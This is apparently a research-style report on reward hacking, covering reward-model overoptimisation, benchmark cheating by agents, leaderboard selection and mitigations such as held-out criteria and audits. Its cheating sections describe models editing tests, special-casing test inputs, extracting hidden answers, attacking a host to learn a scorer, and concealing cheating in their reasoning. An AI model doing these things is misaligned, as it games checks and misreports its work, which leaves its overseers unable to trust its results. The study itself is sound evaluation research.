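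They also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools. Each tool adds a part to the goal (whether the agent uses it correctly), and so do many pairs of tools (whether the agent passes results correctly from one to the other). If every pair matters, 10 tools create 55 parts and 100 tools create 5,050. An evaluator who runs five checks per tool covers 91% of the parts with 10 tools but only 10% with 100.

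But Wang and Huang's equations do not support their conclusion that the severity of hacking increases without bound. Suppose all parts are equally valuable, quality is again the square root of effort, and omitted parts have half the effective weight of measured ones. The loss in total quality peaks at about 6%, when the evaluation covers a third of the parts. When it covers one part in a hundred, the loss is about 0.5%, because almost all the parts then have the same effective weight and get the same effort. The loss could still grow if the few measured parts carried very strong rewards, but that would need a separate argument.

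Transfer between skills is a more serious objection. Wang and Huang assume that effort on one part does not improve the others, but an agent that learns to understand a program better may both repair it and document it better. Suppose each unit of effort on tests also counts as half a unit on documentation. The best plan is then to put all 100 units into tests, which gives a quality of 10 for tests and √50 = 7.07 for documentation. The agent with the halved weight also puts all 100 units into tests, so there is no distortion even though nobody measures documentation.

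Wang and Huang say that such connections weaken the distortion without eliminating it, but this example shows that partial transfer can eliminate it. The distortion returns when less effort carries over. If each unit of effort on tests counts as only a fifth of a unit on documentation, the agent still puts everything into tests and scores 10 on tests and 4.47 on documentation, for a total of 14.47. The best plan scores 8.33 and 6.67, for a total of 15.

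The main question is therefore how much improvement on the indicator carries over to what it omits in real training. A developer can't determine this from correlations across existing models, but could measure an agent's documentation before and after training it on unit tests. I expect a good deal of transfer for skills that depend on understanding the code, and much less for habits such as following a project's style, which an agent can ignore without failing a test.

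The distortion also depends on effort being scarce. If 50 units were enough to complete either part and further effort added nothing, the agent with 100 units would finish the tests and spend the rest on documentation, despite its lower weight. Short tasks with plenty of computing time may work this way. But if the omitted part has no effective weight, the agent has no reason to spend the surplus on it. Some requirements, such as not deleting a branch, take hardly any effort to meet, so the effort model can't explain why an agent violates them.

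Finally, the argument fails if the indicators cover the whole goal. Wang and Huang accept this but regard full coverage as unrealistic outside areas such as formal verification, where a computer proves that a program meets its specification. They add that a single overall score is the worst case, because it compresses every part into one number. But the agent's division of effort depends on what the score responds to, and a single score can respond to every part of the goal. If a maintainer's overall rating rose and fell with how well each requirement was met, in proportion to that requirement's worth, training on the rating would lead to the best division of effort. In practice, it is difficult to get ratings that do this consistently at the scale training needs.

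### Predicting which parts will suffer

Wang and Huang propose a distortion index to find neglected parts before a system is released. For each part, it divides the effective weight by the true weight:

D = effective weight / w

In the first example with a halved weight, D is 1 for tests and 0.5 for documentation. The paper uses this index to explain why chatbots flatter people. If raters can't tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasing mistake, the reward for user satisfaction is too high relative to that for accuracy, so satisfaction has the larger D.

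When the budget is fixed, whether a measured part gets too much or too little effort depends only on the ratios between the parts' D values. Their claim that a part gets too much effort if its D is above 1 and too little if it is below 1 is therefore wrong in this case. For example, if the true weights are both 1 and the effective weights are 0.75 and 0.5, both parts have a D below 1, but the first still gets 69% of the effort instead of half. A developer should compare the parts' D values with one another rather than with 1.

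The inputs are a larger problem. Wang and Huang suggest calculating the evaluation's rewards directly from the reward model, a program that scores a system's answers during training. But a reward model scores text, so a developer first needs examples that differ in documentation quality and little else. The true weights have to come from experts or users, who may disagree and may not know how much documentation they would give up for one more working repair. An error in these weights directly changes the result. If documentation is worth twice what the experts said, and the agent's behaviour is the same, the true D is half the calculated value. The index also leaves out any requirement that nobody listed.

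## What trained systems have done to raise their scores

The effort model in the last section describes an agent that works honestly on whatever the evaluation rewards. Real systems have also raised their scores in cruder ways, and developers can raise a score without improving any system.

An agent can neglect the omitted parts, so that it passes more tests while its documentation gets worse or stands still. It can take a shortcut that satisfies the scorer, such as writing code that returns the right answer only for the inputs in the tests. It can interfere with the scoring process, for instance by editing the tests. Or the developer can try twenty versions and release whichever scores highest, perhaps by luck. Each route leaves different evidence:

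| Route to a higher score | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Neglect of omitted parts | Changes pass honestly, but maintainers find documentation or style no better or worse |
| Shortcut that satisfies the scorer | Changes fail new tests of the same requirement |
| Interference with scoring | Changes fail when the evaluator reruns a clean copy of the original tests |
| Selection by the developer | The chosen version does worse on fresh issues than on those used to choose it |

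Suppose training raises an agent's pass rate from 50% to 70%, and the old version scores 50% on every further check. The new agent scores 66% with a clean copy of the tests, so four points came from interfering with the tests. It scores 60% on new tests of the same requirements, so another six points came from shortcuts. On fresh issues, checked just as strictly, it scores 57%. This three-point drop could be due to the developer's choice among versions or to the model having memorised some of the old issues, so the evaluator also needs to know how many versions the developer tried. The remaining seven points are real improvement in writing working code. Only the maintainers can judge whether the documentation improved too.

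### Optimising against a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the classic measurement of a score rising while its objective falls. The reward models that developers use in training usually learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

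They applied the pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more frequent. To measure how far either method had moved the answers away from the original model's, they used KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it is

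KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 6 for the best of 1,000 answers and about 10 for the best of 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α determines the early gains and β determines how quickly they wear off, and both can vary with the proxy and the method. The gold score for best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). If α is 0.8 and β is 0.16, the score peaks at 1.0 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. By d = 5, the gold score has fallen back to its starting value, although the proxy score has kept rising. With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at log d = α/β − 1.

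Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then tested it by running the experiment up to n = 60,000, which is a much stronger check than fitting a curve to existing results.

Luck alone can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for noise, and each extra proxy point brings on average

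Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

points of gold score. If the two variances are equal, half the apparent gain is real. That would disappoint a developer, but the gold score would never go down. Since it did, the proxy's errors must have had some other pattern, such as larger errors on the unusual answers that score highest.

Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat guessing. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

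The gold model is a substitute for human judgment throughout. The fall in its score shows that its ratings of the answers diverged from the proxy model's, but does not show whether people would have disliked those answers.

### Later work on the same curve

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Removing the reward model therefore does not prevent over-optimisation. Penalising long answers, to stop the model gaining by writing more, changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not solve the problem, and may have made it worse.

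Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true quality of each answer as a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Choosing the best of n draws gains roughly σ√(2 log n) and, by the formula above, moves the model a KL distance of nearly log n. This explains why quality at first rises with the square root of the distance. Data sets a separate limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which a share p is relevant to a given prompt, so nobody can use them to do better than pick the best of about 2pM draws. The gain is therefore at most

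σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Extra data raises this ceiling very slowly. If p is 1%, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. Here too, the gold model stood in for a human judge. Their formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. It mostly refines Gao's result, since it explains the early rise and suggests how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of data. But the ceiling flattens out where Gao's curves turn down, so a developer can't use it to predict how much quality will fall with further optimisation.

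### How often agents cheat

An agent with tools can tamper with the scorer, as well as write answers that score higher than they should. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 and other leading models were cheating in increasingly sophisticated ways on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes one case in which a model altered the function for telling the time to fool the scorer.

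Such behaviour is hard to count because a dishonest pass can look like an honest one. To avoid this problem, Zhong and colleagues built tasks that no agent can pass honestly. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and had a language model change the tests so that they contradicted the written description. Each task has two versions, one with a single test that requires a wrong result and one with two tests that require incompatible results. The agents could read and edit the tests and had several attempts with feedback, but their instructions were to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a flaw.

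GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong test. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which interferes with the scoring. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks, including code that recognised a particular test and returned the output needed to pass it.

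An agent can pass these tasks, whose tests were altered to conflict with the description, only by violating the description, but the violation may not be deliberate. One agent let an outdated setting take precedence, as the altered test required, and justified this as compatibility with older programs. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether that was an excuse or a misunderstanding. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench also found many ordinary tasks whose tests require something the description omits, so an agent gets credit only if it meets the unstated requirement.

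Cheating rates are far lower on ordinary evaluations than on altered ones. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman used an AI tool to search past logs at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented. They distinguish solution contamination, where the agent finds the answer, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task. On SWE-bench Verified, they found successful cheating in about 0.3% of logs, compared with GPT-5's 76% rate on altered tasks from the same benchmark.

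These figures measure different things. Zhong and colleagues measured what an agent does when it can see the tests and has no honest way to pass. In CAISI's logs, an honest solution was usually possible. CAISI's figures are also minimums, because the search may have missed cases.

Even a low rate of cheating can distort a score. In CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, agents attack a server through a known weakness. In 4.8% of logs, the agent succeeded simply by crashing the server. If an agent with a 20% success rate cheated that often, cheating would account for nearly a quarter of its score.

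Newer models still do this. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on cyber tasks in which agents search for hidden strings of text in simulated computer systems. According to CyberScoop, AISI tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. All five tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026), a summary of press coverage, gives 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

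| Evaluation | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench tasks with one wrong test | Impossible tasks passed by GPT-5 | 76% |
| SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests | Impossible tasks passed by GPT-5 | 54% |
| LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong test | Impossible tasks passed by GPT-5 | 2.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, CAISI | Logs with a success due to cheating (minimum) | 0.1% found the answer, 0.2% gamed the grader |
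| Cybench, CAISI | Logs with a success due to cheating (minimum) | 0.3% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI | Logs with a success due to cheating (minimum) | 4.8% |
| Cyber tasks, AISI | Cheating by GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |

The table can't show whether cheating has become more common, because the tasks, the definitions and the models all differ. AISI counts attempts to cheat, while CAISI counts only those that succeeded.

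Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable way to find out. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that models in AISI's tests acknowledged wrongdoing less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task, the model used intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden code that set out the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to score the runs in which the model had cheated.

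METR's estimate of the model's time horizon, the length in human working time of the tasks it completes half the time, depends almost entirely on the treatment of cheating:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
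| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Reported pass rates can differ because evaluators count cheating differently. Suppose that in 100 runs an agent passes 40 honestly, fails 30 without cheating and cheats in the other 30. Its pass rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the runs with cheating are excluded and 70% if cheating counts as success. Counting those runs as failures assumes the agent could not have solved the tasks honestly, which understates its ability if it could have solved some of them. Excluding the runs assumes it would have passed those tasks at the same rate as the rest.

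The time horizons differ much more than these pass rates because the horizons depend heavily on a few long tasks. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI shared, METR believes the model is not far beyond its strongest rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

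A month later, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Choosing the version that scores best

Developers can raise a model's score without the model cheating, as a dispute over Chatbot Arena shows. On this public leaderboard, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models, and found that some developers tested several versions privately and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

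Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of a model to test how much luck affects scores. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the scores' confidence intervals overlap. They do, as one would expect from identical copies, but a developer allowed to publish only the higher score would still have gained 17 points without improving the model.

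The expected gain grows with the number of copies. The confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. In LMArena's own simulation, the gain from 50 copies with 3,000 votes was smaller, at about 11 points, probably because the number of votes behind each score was different.

Singh and colleagues also simulated larger gains, but their paper reports about 100 points from picking the best of 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from the best of 20 in another. If the scores follow a bell curve, these gains require standard deviations of roughly 65 and 27 points. The operators' *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that the chosen spread determines the result, and this objection is convincing. The simulation shows that selection can raise scores, but the size of the gain depends on how much the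 versions really vary.

The operators also distinguish luck from real differences between versions. They argue that the effect of luck fades as a released model collects new votes, and that part of a benchmark's job is to help developers find their best model. This argument works if votes measure the whole objective. If voters favour flattery, new votes will keep favouring the version that flatters, much as users in OpenAI's trial favoured the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply did not address the incentive to submit dozens of versions and hide the weaker scores.

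For example, LMArena's operators said that Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry. They also promised that if more than 10 versions of a new model had been in private testing at once, they would mark its score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes.

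Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of Singh's co-authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena's standing depends on people trusting the scores.

### When training is the cause

Gao's experiment gives the clearest evidence that optimizing for an indicator can worsen results on the objective. The starting model and the proxy stayed the same while optimization increased, and the gold score rose and then fell. It also fell under best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. Selection alone can therefore make the gold score fall if there are enough candidates and the scorer has faults to exploit.

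Singh and colleagues also trained versions of a model on the same amount of material, but raised the share from Chatbot Arena from zero to 70%. The Arena data raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has 500 questions and uses a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show how many points such training would add on the leaderboard itself.

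The measurements of cheating by agents provide much less evidence about training, because none of them compares the same model before and after training. An agent in CAISI's evaluations needs only internet access and a published answer to look up a solution. Likewise, a model whose training data included SWE-bench repairs could recite them even if nobody had trained it to raise its score.

ImpossibleBench gives better evidence about the cause because Zhong and colleagues varied the instructions. On contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 passed more than 85% of the time when told to implement the description and pass all the tests. They still did so without the instruction to pass the tests, so they were not simply obeying it. One would expect this if training had rewarded passing tests, but the agents still received feedback on every failed submission, which also signals that a pass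 is the goal. Under the strictest instructions, which were to stop and report any flawed test, GPT-5's pass rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%.

Comparisons between models are harder to interpret. More capable models generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench, yet the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhong and colleagues also found that agents cheated more when they had a fuller set of tools, and suspect this is because developers mostly train models with such tools. The models differ in too many ways to test that suspicion by comparing them.

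Of the ways systems might raise their scores, neglecting the parts of an objective that a benchmark omits has the least direct evidence. In METR's study with maintainers, GPT-5 ranked much higher on tests than in the maintainers' judgements, as the effort model would predict for a system trained heavily on tests. But GPT-5 differs from its rivals in many ways besides training on tests. Researchers could settle the question by comparing copies of one model from before and after training on unit tests. They could use impossible tasks to check whether cheating had increased, and ask maintainers to review the honest work without knowing which copy wrote it.

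## Ways to keep an evaluation informative when systems are trained against it

Training an agent on its unit-test results makes those results weaker evidence of how good the agent is. A developer can respond by keeping some measurements out of training, measuring more of the goal, having people review the trained agent's work, or training less. These responses address different causes of inflated scores, so a developer will usually need several.

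### Keeping indicators out of training and selection

A developer can use separate indicators to train the agent, to choose between versions, and to evaluate the chosen version. If the agent learns a shortcut that works only on the training indicators, its score on them rises but its score on the held-out indicators does not. *Health-SCORE* (2026) uses this approach for medical answers, with one set of criteria for training and a separate set, written by people for each question, for evaluation.

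*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that criteria held out of training can reveal a decline that criteria like those used in training miss. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical questions that each came with a checklist of criteria. A model judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was their weighted sum. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on checklists like those used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria written by doctors and not used in training. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that the answer should not bury the advice to seek care. The same model judge produced both scores, so the gap comes from the criteria rather than the judge. No clinician scored the answers, which makes the size of the fall less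 certain.

Holding out an indicator also protects against lucky selection, but only once. The version that scores best has usually been partly lucky, and testing it on a fresh set of issues gives an unbiased score. But if the developer dislikes that score, goes back to training and tests again on the same issues, the set becomes part of the selection process and no longer gives an unbiased score.

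A held-out indicator can also miss the same things as the training indicator. New unit tests catch an agent that wrote code just to pass the old ones, but they don't measure documentation either. A system that recognises a test can behave differently during it than in ordinary use, which weakens any evaluation, including one kept entirely out of training.

### Private and renewed tasks

Keeping the tasks secret stops a model from memorising the answers or looking them up. It doesn't stop an agent from neglecting documentation, because that habit works on unseen issues too. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the tasks. OpenAI found the unfair tests in SWE-bench Pro's public set because it could read them, and a private set might have just as many.

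Evaluators can get some of the same protection by using tasks that did not exist when the developer trained the model. For *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans and drew some test questions from preprints dated August and September 2025, after the release of the models they studied. This protection is short-lived, because the next model's training data may include those preprints.

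Replacing tasks makes scores harder to compare over time, unless the evaluator runs an older agent on both the old and new sets. Suppose the older agent passes 60% of the old issues and 58% of the new ones, and the newly trained agent passes 70% and 62%. The gain is ten points on the old issues but only four on the new ones. Apart from sampling error, the other six points are specific to the old set, and the developer should not expect them to carry over to future fault reports.

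Developers can change the scoring criteria as well as the tasks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors. Both methods make it harder for the model to exploit a single badly worded criterion, but neither can reward a quality that no criterion covers.

### More indicators

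The maintainers could add documentation, style and maintainability to the reward, so that the agent no longer gains by neglecting them. They could do this with a rubric-based reward, in which a language model checks a change for these qualities against a list of weighted criteria for the task.

Goel's study is good evidence that such rewards can help. A frozen copy of the original model graded each research plan against criteria drawn from a published paper. It credited a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan followed all seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. In a 225-hour evaluation, machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the research goals and approved 84% of the criteria. Nobody carried out the plans, though, and the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had reasonable first ideas but still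 produced papers that experts rejected.

Each new criterion also gives systems a new indicator to exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Training raised the share of criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind, while the share for the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. It is much easier to list what a good answer contains than to list all the ways an answer can be misleading or bloated.

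The effect on quality depended on whether the judges saw the rubric. The judges, three leading models, preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

### Criteria that must hold together

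*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of this problem to adding up points across criteria. As with the weighted averages discussed earlier, a model that gets the main decision wrong can make up the lost points by meeting easy, minor criteria. The paper's proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into groups and credits a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it.

Suppose an answer meets an easy criterion 50% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time, independently. If the reward is a sum that gives each criterion half the weight, raising either rate by 50 points adds 0.25 to the average reward, so the reward does not favor improvement on the hard criterion. If the reward is 1 when an answer meets both criteria and 0 otherwise, the average starts at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Raising the easy rate to 100% brings it to 0.20, while raising the hard rate to 70% brings it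 to 0.35, so the same 50-point improvement adds two and a half times as much reward when it is on the hard criterion.

| Reward in training | Score on checklists | Score on doctors' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same sum, answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
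| Same criteria, one overall judgement | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss, and shortening the answers recovered almost nothing. But a single overall judgement of the whole checklist did as well as grouping, so the benefit seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately. Better weights, such as those Haupt and colleagues derive, might not help much, because any weighted sum lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. One reweighted version scored 25.3 on the doctors' criteria.

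Even ProRubric left the model 17 points below where it started on those criteria. Points still add up across groups, so the model can raise its score by writing more. Training the same model to imitate a set of good answers, without a judge, gave 66.3 on the doctors' criteria, but that model did worse on exam questions in medicine and science. The problem also varies by subject. In writing tasks, training on the sum of separate criteria improved the held-out scores, though the paper does not establish why.

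A developer can look for this weakness before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the summed reward changed. Naming an extra item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning shifted the reward by about as much as that deletion. A developer could predict from these results that training would favor naming extra items over keeping the most important advice.

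### When the judge becomes the target

Models can also exploit the judge that applies the criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias includes higher scores for long answers, flattery or confident claims. Noise mostly averages out over many answers, but bias does not. If training lowers true quality by one point and raises the bias by two, the score goes up by one.

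To measure how fast this happens, Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria the training judge had newly begun to credit and calculated the share that three leading models all rejected. That share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge on medical questions, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger judge. In a typical error, the judge credited an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement. A better judge therefore helps a great deal with this problem, but even when the stronger judge was used in training, the three models preferred the untrained model's answers when they judged without the rubric.

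Testing a judge on ordinary answers doesn't show how reliable it will be when models are trained against it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger "gold-standard" judge. Two of them agreed with the larger judge almost equally well, at 89.7 and 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement. The first, which used a rubric and scored answers without reasoning, gave high marks to models trained against it, while the larger judge's marks for those models fell.

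The second judge reasoned before scoring, and models trained against it also scored well with the larger judge. The researchers got the same result with a reasoning judge half the size, whose agreement was 85.9. But when they read 100 outputs from a model trained against this smaller judge, they found it had learned to write text that did not do the task but still got high scores from the gold-standard judge. The same model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, a different benchmark with a different judge. Neither the stronger judge nor the separate benchmark was used in training, yet both missed the problem, which people found by reading the answers.

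Combining judges can reduce the bias if their biases differ. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) found that a plain average of several judges did no better than the best single judge. A method that gave more weight to confident judges and dropped answers on which the judges disagreed did better than any single judge on a medical and a science benchmark. This method does not help when all the judges are confidently wrong in the same way, as they might be with the persuasive answers just described.

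### Comparing judges with people

Most of these experiments use a stronger model in place of people. A few compare model judges with human ratings, with mixed results.

In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), people compared answers from a model before and after training without knowing which was which. By majority vote, the trained model won 50.7% of comparisons and lost 8.7%. By majority vote of four model judges, it won 63.3% and lost 13.3%. People called many more ties, but excluding ties, they favoured the trained model about 85% of the time, compared with 83% for the judges. The judges were right that the trained model was better, but they overstated how often the improvement was noticeable. The human raters were few and not experts, so they may have missed errors that a specialist would see.

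*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) tested its evaluation judge on 150 responses from 11 models. The three authors rated how harmful each response was without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge scored 0.79 with the human raters, who scored 0.81 with one another. The test is useful because it covers responses from different stages of training, when a judge is most likely to fail. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) compared its training judge and its evaluation judge with doctors' labels and found that the evaluation judge agreed with the doctors more. The evaluation judge should be the more accurate of the two because its errors would hide errors in training.

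Some judges are badly wrong even when nobody has trained a system against them. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked literature reviews written by people above those written by AI systems, but a model judge reversed the order, giving the human reviews an Elo score of 310 and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490. From the first step, training on that judge's scores would have pushed a model away from what the experts valued.

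People can also improve the criteria in advance. *ClinAlign* (2026) reports better results from rubrics that doctors had edited than from unedited ones, and credits the edits with removing vague items that a model could exploit. Rubrics built from general principles that the researchers extracted from the doctors' work did about as well on the same questions, so a modest amount of expert time may be enough to improve many rubrics.

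### Random reviews after training

A blind review of randomly chosen changes from the old and new agents can catch problems that every automated indicator has missed, including neglected documentation. A small sample will miss rare failures, as the earlier calculations showed, and the review is too slow to guide training step by step. The slowness is partly an advantage because it gives the agent little chance to adapt to the reviewers.

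A developer might also audit runs during training and deduct reward for shortcuts. Suppose that copying the official repair earns the agent 0.3 more reward on average than honest work. The developer audits a share a of the runs, an audit detects the copying 80% of the time, and the penalty is 1. The shortcut's average advantage is then

0.3 − a × 0.8 × 1

This is negative only if a is greater than 0.3/0.8, so the developer must audit more than 37.5% of runs before the shortcut lowers the agent's average reward. The agent doesn't need to calculate this, because training makes whatever behavior gets more reward on average more frequent.

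The required audit rate depends heavily on how often audits detect the copying. If they detect it only 40% of the time, the developer must audit more than 75% of runs, and at 30% or below, even auditing every run does not make the shortcut unprofitable. If auditors also penalise 5% of honest runs by mistake, the original threshold rises from 37.5% to 40%. Tripling the penalty lowers the original threshold to 12.5%, but also triples the penalty for honest runs flagged by mistake.

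People can't audit answers at the scale of a training run. The medical training runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* each generated eight answers to 64 questions at every step for 300 steps, or 153,600 answers in total. Auditing 37.5% of them would take 57,600 reviews, or 14,400 hours at fifteen minutes each. The auditor would have to be a model, which the agent could learn to exploit like any other judge.

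Penalties can also favour the shortcuts that audits miss. Suppose the developer audits half of all runs and deducts 1 for each shortcut detected, and two shortcuts each gain 0.3. Audits detect the first shortcut 80% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. They detect the second 10% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.3 − 0.05 = +0.25. Training will tend to replace the first with the second. Detected cheating then falls towards zero, which looks like success, even though actual cheating may have increased.

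This argument rests on arithmetic and does not show how often this happens in practice. It gives developers a reason to remove opportunities to cheat where they can, for example by deleting the official repair from the version history, which works whether or not anyone would have caught the agent. It also gives them a reason to keep at least one detection method out of the reward, so that they can still use it to measure how much cheating remains.

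### Limits on optimisation

The developer can also limit how much training changes the model, either by stopping early or by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the trained model and a reference model, usually the starting one. Both methods limit how much the model can exploit a flaw in the indicator, but they don't remove the flaw, and they may also prevent some real improvement.

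The evidence for the penalty is poor. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect as stopping training early. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a stronger penalty restored the score on the doctors' criteria only by keeping the model from learning much. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that it did not prevent their models from exploiting the judge.

Early stopping works better if the developer knows when to stop, which the training score doesn't show. Under the weak judge in Mahmoud's experiments, performance on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200. By step 450, the model had lost a quarter of its gain, though its training score was still rising. A held-out indicator would have revealed the peak if the developer had checked it often enough. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a similar run fell from 55.8 to 35.9 on the doctors' criteria within the first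 50 steps.

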